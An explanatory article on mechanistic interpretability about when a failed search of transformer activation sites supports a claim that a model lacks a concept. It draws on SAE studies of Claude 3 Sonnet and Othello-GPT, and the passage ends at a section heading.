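# Which Layer and Activation Site to Search Before Concluding That a Language Model Lacks a Representation

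## Where a concept can sit in a transformer, and what an absence claim says

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work on language models is a search for concepts. A researcher records the vectors of numbers that a model computes while it processes text, then looks for a pattern that tracks some property of the text, such as its language or the city it mentions. If the search finds nothing, the researcher may conclude that the model does not represent the concept. This conclusion is an absence claim, and how well the search supports it depends on where the researcher looked and with what tool.

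Absence claims matter for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "verifying the absence of a capability" among the tasks that require examining a model's internals, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. For example, an auditor who wants to say that a model has no representation of being tested is making an absence claim about a network with dozens of layers and several places to look in each.

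### One layer, step by step

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector. This vector starts as an embedding that depends only on the token, and a stack of layers then updates it. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately.

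Write hₗ for the residual stream as it enters layer l. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the layer in four steps, which hold for the Llama and Qwen models they study and for most others:

1. The attention block reads the stream and computes an output: aₗ = Attnₗ(Norm(hₗ)).
2. The layer adds that output to the stream: h′ₗ = hₗ + aₗ.
3. The MLP block reads the updated stream and computes its own output: mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(h′ₗ)).
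4. The layer adds that too, and the result enters the next layer: hₗ₊₁ = h′ₗ + mₗ.

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a block reads it. Nothing in a layer overwrites the stream. Blocks only add to it (the usual word is "write"), so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have written:

hₗ = h₀ + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₗ₋₁ + mₗ₋₁)

The attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head applies linear maps to the stream to get a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The attention score for a position t and an earlier position t′ is the dot product of the query at t with the key at t′, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A softmax turns the scores for t into weights that sum to one, and the head's output at t is the weighted sum of the value vectors. The block then concatenates the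 outputs of all heads and multiplies the result by one matrix, the output projection, to get aₗ. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding each result to the stream independently, so aₗ is a sum over heads.

The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get mₗ. The entries between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons.

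That gives five activation sites, places in a layer where a researcher can read a vector for each token position:

| Activation site | What the vector holds |
|---|---|
| Residual stream (hₗ, h′ₗ or hₗ₊₁) | The sum of the embedding and all writes so far |
| Per-head outputs | The heads' outputs laid end to end, before the output projection |
| Attention output (aₗ) | What the attention block adds to the stream in this layer |
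| MLP neurons | The MLP's middle entries, typically four times as many as the stream has |
| MLP output (mₗ) | What the MLP block adds to the stream in this layer |

The table omits attention scores because they are not vectors at any of these sites. Each score belongs to a pair of positions, so on a text of T tokens each head has a T-by-T grid of scores. This grid determines which positions the head copies from. A model could link a pronoun to a name in the grid alone, and a search of all five sites would then find only what the head copied as a result. A researcher could also search the queries and keys, which do belong to single positions, but a score comes from comparing a query with a key, and each vector is only half of that comparison.

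### Dictionaries and probes

A residual stream has a few thousand entries at most sizes of model, and many researchers think that models represent far more features than that, each as a direction that overlaps a little with the others. A feature here means a property of the input that the model itself represents. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such directions apart. It takes the vector x from one site, encodes it as a much longer list of numbers z, and decodes z back into an approximation x̂:

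z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity in z, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few active entries. Each entry is a latent, with an activation value (its number in z) and a decoder direction (its column in W_dec), and all the latents together form the dictionary. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. Neither version specifies in advance which concepts the latents should represent, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each latent responds to, and a latent may not match a feature.

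*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers usually train SAEs at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. However, an SAE labelled "attention" may not read the attention output. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the "attention" SAEs read the per-head outputs, which have 2,048 entries in the 2B model, compared with 2,304 for the residual stream. Laptev and colleagues could not compare decoder directions between the two spaces, so they trained their own attention-output SAEs. Barez and colleagues call the attention output the least studied of the three usual sites.

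With a linear probe, the researcher starts from the concept instead. They label examples with and without it, then fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that g(w·x + b) predicts the label, where x is the activation vector and g turns a number into a probability. The probe can use every entry of x at once, but it tests only for the distinction that the labels mark.

### Three claims of different strength

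Suppose a researcher trains an SAE at one site, tests every latent against labelled examples of a concept, and finds none that fits. The result could support any of these claims:

- This dictionary has no latent for the concept.
- This site does not carry the concept.
- The model does not represent the concept anywhere.

Each claim implies the ones above it. For example, an SAE computes its latents only from the site's vector, so if the vector carries no trace of the concept, no latent can track it. A claim does not imply the ones below it, and most problems with absence claims come from assuming that it does.

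The claim that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary has no latent for a concept needs the least evidence. It requires only a labelled test set, a score for each latent and a pass mark fixed in advance. The claim covers only one training run, however. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. In five of their models, only 47–63% of the latents in one run had a close match in another, so a concept with no latent in one run could have one in the next. Testing latents one at a time can also miss a concept that the dictionary represents with several latents together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that many concepts lie along curved surfaces in activation space, and that an SAE can capture such a surface with a group of latents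 that span it or with many latents that each cover one patch.

Failing to find an SAE latent for a concept is weak evidence that the site doesn't represent it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares single SAE latents with linear probes on the same 256-entry representation, in a physics model that processes neutrino events. A probe predicted the error in the model's estimate of direction with an AUROC of 0.925 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), while no individual latent passed the validation tests for it. The evidence for language models is less direct. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) finds that a good part of what the Gemma Scope SAEs fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 9B is linear structure, which an SAE could in principle have captured. SAEs trained at the same site on only clinical text left less of this structure unreconstructed.

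A claim that a concept is absent from a site needs a search with labels. If a linear probe fails at the token positions where the concept ought to be, despite plenty of examples, and the same procedure succeeds on another concept of similar difficulty, the failure is fairly good evidence of absence, but not conclusive. Barez and colleagues list "concluding that a property is not encoded based on low probe accuracy" among the inappropriate uses of probing, since the probe may be too weak.

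A stronger, nonlinear probe creates the opposite problem, because it could work out the concept by itself. Everything a model computes about a text follows from the tokens, so the embeddings at all positions together already contain, in the strict sense, all the information the model will ever have about the text. If a powerful enough probe derived the concept from those embeddings, its success would show what the probe can compute, not what the model represents. "Carries" therefore has to mean something like "holds in a form that a simple probe can use", and a careful absence claim should specify the probe, as in "no linear probe trained on N examples beats a baseline at this site". Barez and colleagues recommend a baseline that retrains the probe on random labels, to show how much accuracy it can get from meaningless patterns.

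The claim about the whole model needs all of this at every layer and every site. Even that would leave out the attention scores and could miss cross-layer superposition, where several layers each write part of a feature and no single layer holds the whole. Cross-layer superposition is part of the reason for using crosscoders, which are dictionaries shared by several layers. Researchers can also use transcoders, which predict a block's output from its input, to look for concepts in the step a block performs. No finite list of searches proves the claim, but convincing evidence of the concept anywhere in the model refutes it. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures that matter for refusal may exist that nobody has identified. They are equally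 cautious about comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, because even if a latent shows up only in the fine-tuned one, the original may still have representations that could produce the same behaviour.

### Why people search the residual stream, and what they miss

If a researcher can search only one site, the residual stream is the sensible choice. It is the sum of all earlier writes, so one search at layer 20 covers the output of forty blocks, and later layers have no other way to receive what earlier layers computed. Elhage and colleagues add that information a block writes to the stream persists unless a later block deletes it.

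In *MoRFI*, a typical case, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) looked for latents that change as fine-tuning teaches a model new facts. They read only the middle layer's residual stream in each of their three models, because earlier work places factual associations there. They found latents that, when adjusted, recover some of the knowledge lost in fine-tuning. One layer is enough for a positive finding like this, but finding nothing there would have been little evidence about the other layers.

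A search at one layer can miss a concept that the model writes at a later layer. Laptev and colleagues compare decoder directions between neighbouring sites to see whether a latent in the residual stream was already there before the layer or is "newborn" from the attention or MLP block. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the share of latents that came from MLP blocks began to fall only after layer 18. A search at layer 13 would miss anything added between layers 13 and 18.

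A later write can also cancel an earlier one. One reason to expect this is that clearing space would be useful. By Elhage and colleagues' count, halfway through a 50-layer model the stream has carried the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed cancellation in a small four-layer model. They measured how much of the output of one head in the first layer (layer 0) remained in the stream, as the dot product of the stream with the head's output divided by the output's squared norm. The ratio stayed close to 1 through layer 1. In layer 2, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90.7% of the output, and the ratio after that attention block was 0.12. When the researchers stopped those six heads from reading the first head's output, the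 ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to what the first head had written.

Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that this is one head in one very small model. There are hints of the same thing in a much larger one. Csordás and colleagues found that over much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, blocks tend to write against the current direction of the residual stream. The researchers interpret this as erasing, but they used ten maths problems and warn that the interpretation is unreliable if features overlap.

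Finally, a block may move a concept to a new direction. A search that reuses a direction from another layer will then fail. For example, a probe fitted at layer 5 can detect nothing at layer 20 even though the concept is still present there in a different direction. Laptev and colleagues match latents only between consecutive layers and chain the matches, because matching directly between distant layers is difficult. Researchers can refit a probe at each layer with little compute, but training an SAE at each layer takes much more.

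### A small share of the variance

A concept can also be present in the residual stream, intact and in a known direction, and still get no latent because its component is too small relative to the rest of the stream. In an invented example, a head writes a component of norm 3 in the concept's direction, the full attention output has norm 10, and the residual stream it joins has norm 100. If the component is perpendicular to the rest, it makes up 3²/10² = 9% of the squared norm of the attention output, while the same component makes up only 3²/100² = 0.09% of the squared norm of the stream.

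Now imagine training an SAE on each site. Trainers commonly rescale activations so that a typical vector has norm 1, which makes the component 0.3 long at the attention output and 0.03 long in the stream. If a latent points exactly along the component, it contributes (s − z)² + λz to the loss, where s is the component's rescaled length and z is the latent's activation value. This is smallest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.1 (also invented), the latent fires only when s is above 0.05. It fires at 0.25 on the attention output but never on the stream, where any positive activation would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error.

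A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it can still leave out the concept because components compete for a fixed number of latents. Suppose it can use 64 latents per token. An attention output with squared norm 100 has room for at most eleven perpendicular components of norm 3 or more, so our concept's component is always large enough to get one of the 64. A residual stream with squared norm 10,000 has room for 1,111 such components, so larger ones can take all 64.

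Rarity makes the problem worse because the loss is averaged over all training tokens. If the concept appears at one token in a thousand, its share of the stream's total falls from 0.09% to 0.00009%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the effect on artificial data, where the true features are known. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all from the most frequent.

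Real streams can be more lopsided than the invented one. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction, the first principal component, holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values that early MLP blocks write into a few dimensions. An SAE gets most of its score from reconstructing that one direction. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. If the main direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction, or about 890 times for this model. Citing "99.96% explained" therefore does little to support an absence claim, because that figure barely measures how well the SAE reconstructs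 small components.

The severity of this problem varies considerably. In Llama 3.1 8B it occurs mostly at the first token, and excluding that position cuts the direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen the share stays at 99.7%. For the released Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the factor is only about 2.1. Delisle and Tan's fix, which removes the main direction before training and adds it back afterwards, reduced the error on the rest by 33.9% in Qwen and by under 5% in the other models they tested, so much remains unexplained even with the fix.

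Depth also affects where a concept can be found. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially over the layers in several models. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the blocks' outputs drop sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the network, most of all for attention, and rise again only in the last few layers. A concept that an attention block writes in the second half is therefore the most likely to have a latent in a dictionary for the attention output but none in a dictionary for the stream.

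A linear probe mostly avoids the problem because it can put a large weight on a small component. It will detect the concept well as long as the rest of the stream does not vary much in the same direction. The model's later layers also read the stream through linear maps, so a component with 0.09% of the squared norm can still strongly affect the model's behavior.

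## Claude 3 Sonnet: one middle layer and the missing London boroughs

Until 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small language models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model Anthropic had released that March. They found latents for famous people, cities, bugs in code and deception, and could change the model's behaviour by turning some of them up or down. They also tried to estimate how much their search had missed, and London's boroughs are the clearest example.

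All three SAEs in "Scaling Monosemanticity" were trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so SAEs take less compute to train and run on it. The researchers also expected it to have less cross-layer superposition, and earlier work suggested that the middle of a model would contain interesting, abstract features.

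On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That could leave as much as a third of the variance unexplained. Many latents in the larger SAEs were also dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| SAE | Latents | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
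| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest, but had only about 12 times as many working latents.

### The borough test

To check coverage, the researchers chose families of concepts and looked for a latent for each member. They prompted the model with a short phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater decided whether any explanation specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would barely pass.

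Sonnet could list all of the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in the 34M SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs and found none for the other 13 or so.

This test supports only the weakest of the three absence claims, that the dictionary has no latent for those boroughs. The model's answers show that it does represent them somewhere. The test is unusually informative because an auditor normally doesn't know whether the model has the concept being searched for. Here the researchers knew that it did, and the search still failed for about 40% of the boroughs. The failure rate could be quite different for other kinds of concept.

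Even the weakest claim depends on the five-latent cutoff. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent was the one for that bridge, but the next four were related latents, such as one for the word "bridge" in several languages. A borough latent that ranked sixth would have counted as missing. High activation is also a poor guide to importance. When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects on the answer but was only the 70th most active across the prompt. But the cutoff probably explains few of the missing boroughs, since a latent for a name should fire strongly on that name.

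### A dictionary too small for rare concepts

One explanation for the missing boroughs is that the dictionary was too small. Rare concepts contribute little to the training loss, so the dictionary could lack latents for rarely mentioned boroughs even if the middle layer represented them well.

Templeton and colleagues used chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables to test how SAE coverage depends on a concept's frequency. They chose 100–200 concepts per category, all with single-word names that have few other common meanings. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data, then checked whether each SAE had a latent for the concept. Elements mentioned often almost always had latents, while those mentioned rarely or not at all did not. Larger SAEs covered rarer concepts, and coverage began at a similar frequency in all four categories.

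The relationship was surprisingly regular. The chance that an SAE had a latent for a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over its number of alive latents:

f₅₀ ≈ 1 / N_alive

This is about one mention per million tokens for the 1M SAE and about one per 12 million for the 34M SAE. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by N_alive and plotted coverage against the result, the curves for the three SAEs nearly overlapped. By the same rule, a concept that appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents.

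This is good evidence for the dictionary explanation, because all three SAEs use activations from the same layer. If the 34M SAE has a latent for a rare element and the 1M SAE has none, the middle layer represents the element, but it is missing from the smaller dictionary. Someone who searched only the 1M SAE would be wrong to blame the layer. For example, the 4M and 34M SAEs have a group of earthquake latents close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and the 1M SAE has nothing like them there.

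The link with frequency is weaker evidence on its own. The SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so names that were rare in one were also rare in the other. The model may represent rare names more weakly or in different layers, in which case frequency would predict missing latents for reasons unrelated to the dictionary.

The September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that even the 34M SAE had few latents specific to biological weapons. Adding synthetic text about the subject to the SAE's training data produced more of these latents, including one for text about modifying pathogens. The model was still Claude 3 Sonnet, so the earlier lack of latents probably came from the SAE's training data. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary and gives no counts.

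The same problem could affect concepts that matter in a safety audit. The original SAEs' training text contained no conversations in Sonnet's chat format. A concept that comes up mainly in those conversations would have been rare in that text, even if the deployed model used it often. Some latents did generalise well beyond their training text (the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on photographs of the bridge), but this helps only with concepts the SAE has already learned.

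Other work finds that SAEs tend to miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) studied image models and attributed an SAE's failure on purple underparts, a bird marking, to the small number of photographs that show it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) changed the training objective to put more weight on the examples the SAE reconstructs worst, and some of the resulting latents specialised in rare concepts.

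Dictionary size and frequency probably don't fully explain which features an SAE finds. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside critique, counts 22 safety-related latents that the paper lists for the 1M SAE, only seven of which have a listed counterpart in the 34M SAE. It concludes that whether an SAE finds a given feature may depend on the random seed. The count covers only latents that the paper lists, though, and one commenter was 80% confident that a search of the full 34M SAE would find at least some of the others. General latents can also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. For instance, one San Francisco latent in the 1M SAE corresponds to eleven in the 34M SAE.

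An SAE can represent a concept without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Several latents could identify a London borough in the same way.

### How far short the dictionary fell

The researchers did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features in Sonnet, "even if we restrict ourselves to the middle layer we focused on". They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short, and they had no estimate of the total and no way to tell when they had reached it.

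In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, co-author Chris Olah gave a rough argument that the dictionary had far fewer latents than the model has features. It had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops there and can answer questions about where streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, and the model has a feature for each place, there should be at least a hundred times as many features for places as for neighbourhoods, each much rarer. Some of the knowledge may instead come from combinations of more general features, so this is closer to a guess than a measurement.

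Closing a gap of that size by training a larger dictionary would take a great deal of compute. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training data. If an SAE has to encounter a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, as the researchers suggest, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so the compute grows with the square of that number. A dictionary 100 times larger would then take 10,000 times as much compute to train, for just one layer. The researchers expected that finding all the features in all layers with current methods would take much more compute than training the model itself.

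### Was the middle layer the wrong place to look?

If the frequency result extends to boroughs, a larger SAE at the middle layer should find the remaining ones. This is an extrapolation, because no SAE in the study found them and the frequency test covered single-word names in other categories, whereas some boroughs have longer names, such as Tower Hamlets.

The best argument for the middle layer is that the dictionary trained on it had latents for the other 60% of boroughs. Boroughs are similar concepts, so a model that represents Camden at the middle layer probably represents Lewisham there too (the paper does not list the missing boroughs). But a model could recognise common names by the middle layer and need a few more layers for rare ones. The missing boroughs might then be rare ones that are represented only after the layer searched. The study cannot rule this out, because either a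 larger dictionary or a different layer could help find them, and it varied only the dictionary.

Other results in the study suggest that the layer does matter. The researchers estimated how much each latent in the middle layer affected the model's next word. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the five most important latents were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are plausible steps towards "Sacramento". On some other prompts, the important latents mostly concerned the wording of the input or the word about to come out, with no interesting steps in between. The researchers suspected that most of the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the middle layer. In preliminary results, SAEs at earlier or later layers revealed intermediate steps of various other computations.

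Training a linear probe for each missing borough would have been an easy way to test the layer explanation. The SAE would have been at fault if the probes had worked on the middle layer's residual stream, but the layer would have been the better explanation if they had failed there and worked at another layer. The researchers did build simple probes by subtracting the average activations on a few examples without a concept from those on a few examples with it. They built them for concepts that already had latents, to compare the two methods, so the probes provide no evidence about the missing boroughs.

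### Features spread over several layers

Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are spread across several layers, which is called cross-layer superposition. If so, the question of which layer holds a concept often has no single answer. Training adjusts every layer at once to improve the model's predictions. If later layers receive the right total, the predictions are equally good whether layer 17 wrote a feature, layer 18 wrote it, or each wrote part. Training therefore does not determine which layer implements a feature, and the feature can end up spread across several.

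Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* why a split like this is natural in a transformer. Two neighbouring layers are almost parallel branches, except that the second also receives the first's output. The model can therefore divide a one-step computation between them, which is especially plausible when it has more layers than the computation has steps.

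Here is an invented example. Let p be 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let q and r do the same for two unrelated properties. Suppose that the MLP blocks in layers 10 and 11 both write along a direction d:

m₁₀ = (p + q − r) d

m₁₁ = (p − q + r) d

m₁₀ + m₁₁ = 2p d

If only one of the three is present, the output of layer 10 looks the same for p and q, and the output of layer 11 looks the same for p and r. A search of either MLP output would find a direction that responds to two unrelated things. The sum of the two outputs responds only to p, and the residual stream after layer 11 contains that sum, assuming no other block writes along d. An SAE there could learn a clean latent for the concept without information about which layer wrote which part.

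For this reason, the researchers expected the residual stream to help, since one SAE trained on the sum may be enough to untangle any cross-layer superposition among earlier layers. But the sum doesn't include what later layers will write. In the example, an SAE that reads the stream between layers 10 and 11 gets only p + q − r. A latent along d would fire for q as well as for p, and a researcher looking for p would probably reject it. Templeton and colleagues say that features partly represented by later layers "will still be impossible to properly interpret", and they consider the problem very fundamental.

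Moving the SAE to the last layer would not solve this, because later blocks can also erase or rotate what earlier blocks wrote. Lindsey and colleagues proposed crosscoders to address this problem.

The 2024 study did not measure how many of Sonnet's features are in cross-layer superposition. Finding the same concept in many layers would not be enough to show this, because one layer may have written the feature and later layers left it unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes such persistent features from those that several layers form jointly. An SAE on the residual stream at any later layer could find a persistent feature, but a middle-layer search may find only part of a jointly formed one. The review found no published bound on how many features a model could represent jointly, so theory does not yet limit how many a single-layer search could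 miss.

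## Othello-GPT: 9 board features found at layer 6 and about 30 at layer 3

A London borough could be missing from the dictionary's features because of the dictionary itself or because of the layer, and a probe at the same layer would have helped to tell which. Researchers have compared dictionaries with probes at the same layer in much smaller transformers that learn board games, most often Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so the disc on a square can change colour many times after it is played.

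Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the original Othello-GPT on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. Each token names the square a player has just filled. The model never receives the board or the rules, but it makes errors in predicting legal moves only about 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues read the contents of each square from the model's activations with nonlinear probes, and Neel Nanda and colleagues later did so with linear probes. As Millière and Buckner (2024) recount in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, editing the activations along the probes' directions changed the predicted moves to fit the edited board, so the model uses this information.

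Othello-GPT is a good test for SAEs because its board features are known to exist and a short program can label every square at every move.

The choice of labels also matters. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had error rates of 20% or more, while probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" had error rates as low as 0.5%. The model predicts both players' moves, and it represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. A researcher who tried only the first set might have concluded that the model has no accurate linear representation of the board.

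### Nine latents out of a possible 180

In 2024 Robert Huben, who also writes as Robert Aizi, tested whether an SAE would learn latents for these features without labels. He trained his own Othello-GPT with the same 8 layers and 512-entry residual stream as the original, but on only 640,000 games. It got legal moves wrong 5% of the time. He then trained linear probes on the residual stream just after the MLP block of layer 6. The board's 64 squares, each with three possible states, gave him 192 square-and-state pairs to look for.

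Huben used AUROC to score probes and latents on each pair of a square and a state, such as "this square is empty". AUROC is the probability that the score is higher for a random position where the statement is true than for a random position where it is false, with ties counting as half. He set the pass mark at 0.9, which he called semi-arbitrary. Probes passed for 180 of the 192 pairs. The other 12 were the three states of the four central squares, which already hold discs when the game starts.

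The SAE had 1,024 latents, of which about 122 were active at a time, enough for one per square. Only nine latents passed, and each detected whether a square was empty. The best latent for detecting which player's disc was on a square scored 0.86, on a corner square.

These are the easiest facts about the board. Outside the centre, a square is empty unless its token has already appeared. A corner disc can never change colour, so it always belongs to whoever played it. For any other disc, the model has to keep track of flips, and the SAE had no good latent for the resulting colour.

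The pass mark is stricter than it looks, because a latent is silent on most inputs. Suppose a latent always fires at the same strength, on a share p of the positions where a fact is true and a share q of those where it is false. Then:

AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

A latent that never fires wrongly (q = 0) passes only if it fires on more than 80% of the true cases. If five latents with q = 0 each fired on a different fifth of the true cases, together they would track the fact without error, but each would score 0.6 and fail.

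### Moving to layer 3

Readers suggested that Huben try earlier layers and untie the SAE's weights. In the first SAE, the decoder matrix was the transpose of the encoder matrix, so each latent had to read and write along the same direction.

The layer made the larger difference. Layers 2 and 3 worked best, with up to 30 passing latents at layer 3. Nearly all of these were for squares in the ring next to the centre or on the edge of the board, and only one was for the ring in between. Untying the weights then helped slightly, mainly in layers 2–4, which already had the most passing latents. Huben revised his headline figure from 9 to 33 of 180.

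Taken at face value, the change of layer accounts for about 21 of the 24 extra latents and the untied weights for three. The difference of three could easily be chance, but the effect of the layer is too large for that. In *Research Report: Alternative sparsity methods for sparse autoencoders with OthelloGPT*, Quaisley (2024) trained another SAE with untied weights on layer 3 of Huben's model and got 35 by Huben's way of counting, or 29 if two latents for the same pair count once.

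Other changes to the dictionary can matter a lot, though. Quaisley kept the layer fixed and tried five other ways of making the latents sparse. The best SAE from each had between 21 and 45 passing latents. The SAE with 45 used a variant of TopK that shrinks the smaller entries instead of removing them. Quaisley chose the settings partly by guesswork and does not regard the result as strong evidence for any one method, but it shows that layer 3 can yield more than 33 passing latents.

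The fraction "33 of 180" also combines results from different layers. The 180 comes from probes at layer 6, while the 33 comes from layer 3, where a probe might read fewer pairs. The SAE could therefore have found more than 18% of the pairs that layer 3 carries.

Two other groups got similar results on the original, better-trained model. One trained SAEs of several sizes at layer 6 and described the results as extremely similar to Huben's, but did not publish a count. The other compared layers and found few latents for single squares in the later layers and more in the middle ones. Many of the later-layer latents responded to combinations of neighbouring squares.

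### The same-site probe test

Huben's comparison at layer 6 is a model for how to investigate a failed search. The probe and the SAE must read the same site at the same token positions, and the researcher must score both on the same labelled examples. The results to interpret are:

| Linear probe | SAE latents | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | None fits | The site carries the concept and the dictionary missed it |
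| Fails | None fits | The site may not carry the concept in linear form, so search other sites and layers |
| Fails | One fits | Something is wrong with the probe's training |

The last row follows from how an SAE works. In a standard SAE, a latent is above a threshold exactly when a weighted sum of the activations is above that threshold, so each latent is a linear classifier. A well-trained probe should do at least about as well as the best single latent.

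If the probe and the SAE both fail at a site, the labels are worth rechecking before searching elsewhere. Both methods could do badly with "black" and "white" as labels, even at a site that encodes the whole board.

According to the test, 171 pairs are missing at layer 6 of Huben's model because of the dictionary. The original model probably has no second copy of the board, written in other directions, that an SAE could have learned instead. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained probes at the end of layer 5 that were 99.4% accurate. For each square, they removed the two directions that separate its three states and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three states, so any latent that tracks a square at that site has to read those two directions.

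Although the probe test showed that layer 6 carries the board features, the SAE found only 9 of them there, compared with about 30 at layer 3. A probe can show that a site carries a concept, but not that an SAE is likely to learn a latent for it there. Training the same kind of SAE at another layer is therefore still worthwhile when a probe finds a concept that the SAE missed.

### Was the SAE undertrained?

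Huben's critics pointed out that his model made many more errors than the original and that his SAE had seen too little data. One critic suggested using 10 or 100 times as much data.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues largely answer this objection in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024). They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original Othello-GPT, with up to 8,192 latents each, and as many on a chess model of the same architecture. All of the SAEs take the residual stream after the sixth layer as input. For Othello, the team looked for 128 board features, one for a black disc and one for a white disc on each of the 64 squares.

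They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (how often a latent is right when it fires) with recall (how many of the true cases it catches). Their "coverage" measure takes the best single latent for each fact and averages the scores. Their "reconstruction" measure lets latents work together. It collects every latent that is at least 95% precise for a fact, then predicts the fact whenever any of them fires. The best results were:

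| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Single latents still did far worse than probes, so a weak model or a small SAE does not fully explain Huben's result. However, groups of latents recovered nearly the whole Othello board. The best dictionaries divided each square's state among several latents, so a test that looks for one latent per concept would have missed most of the board information.

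This matters for absence claims because researchers usually test one latent per concept. Testing groups is harder when they don't know which latents belong together. Karvonen and colleagues needed labels to build their groups, and anyone with those labels could train a probe instead.

### Are squares the right units?

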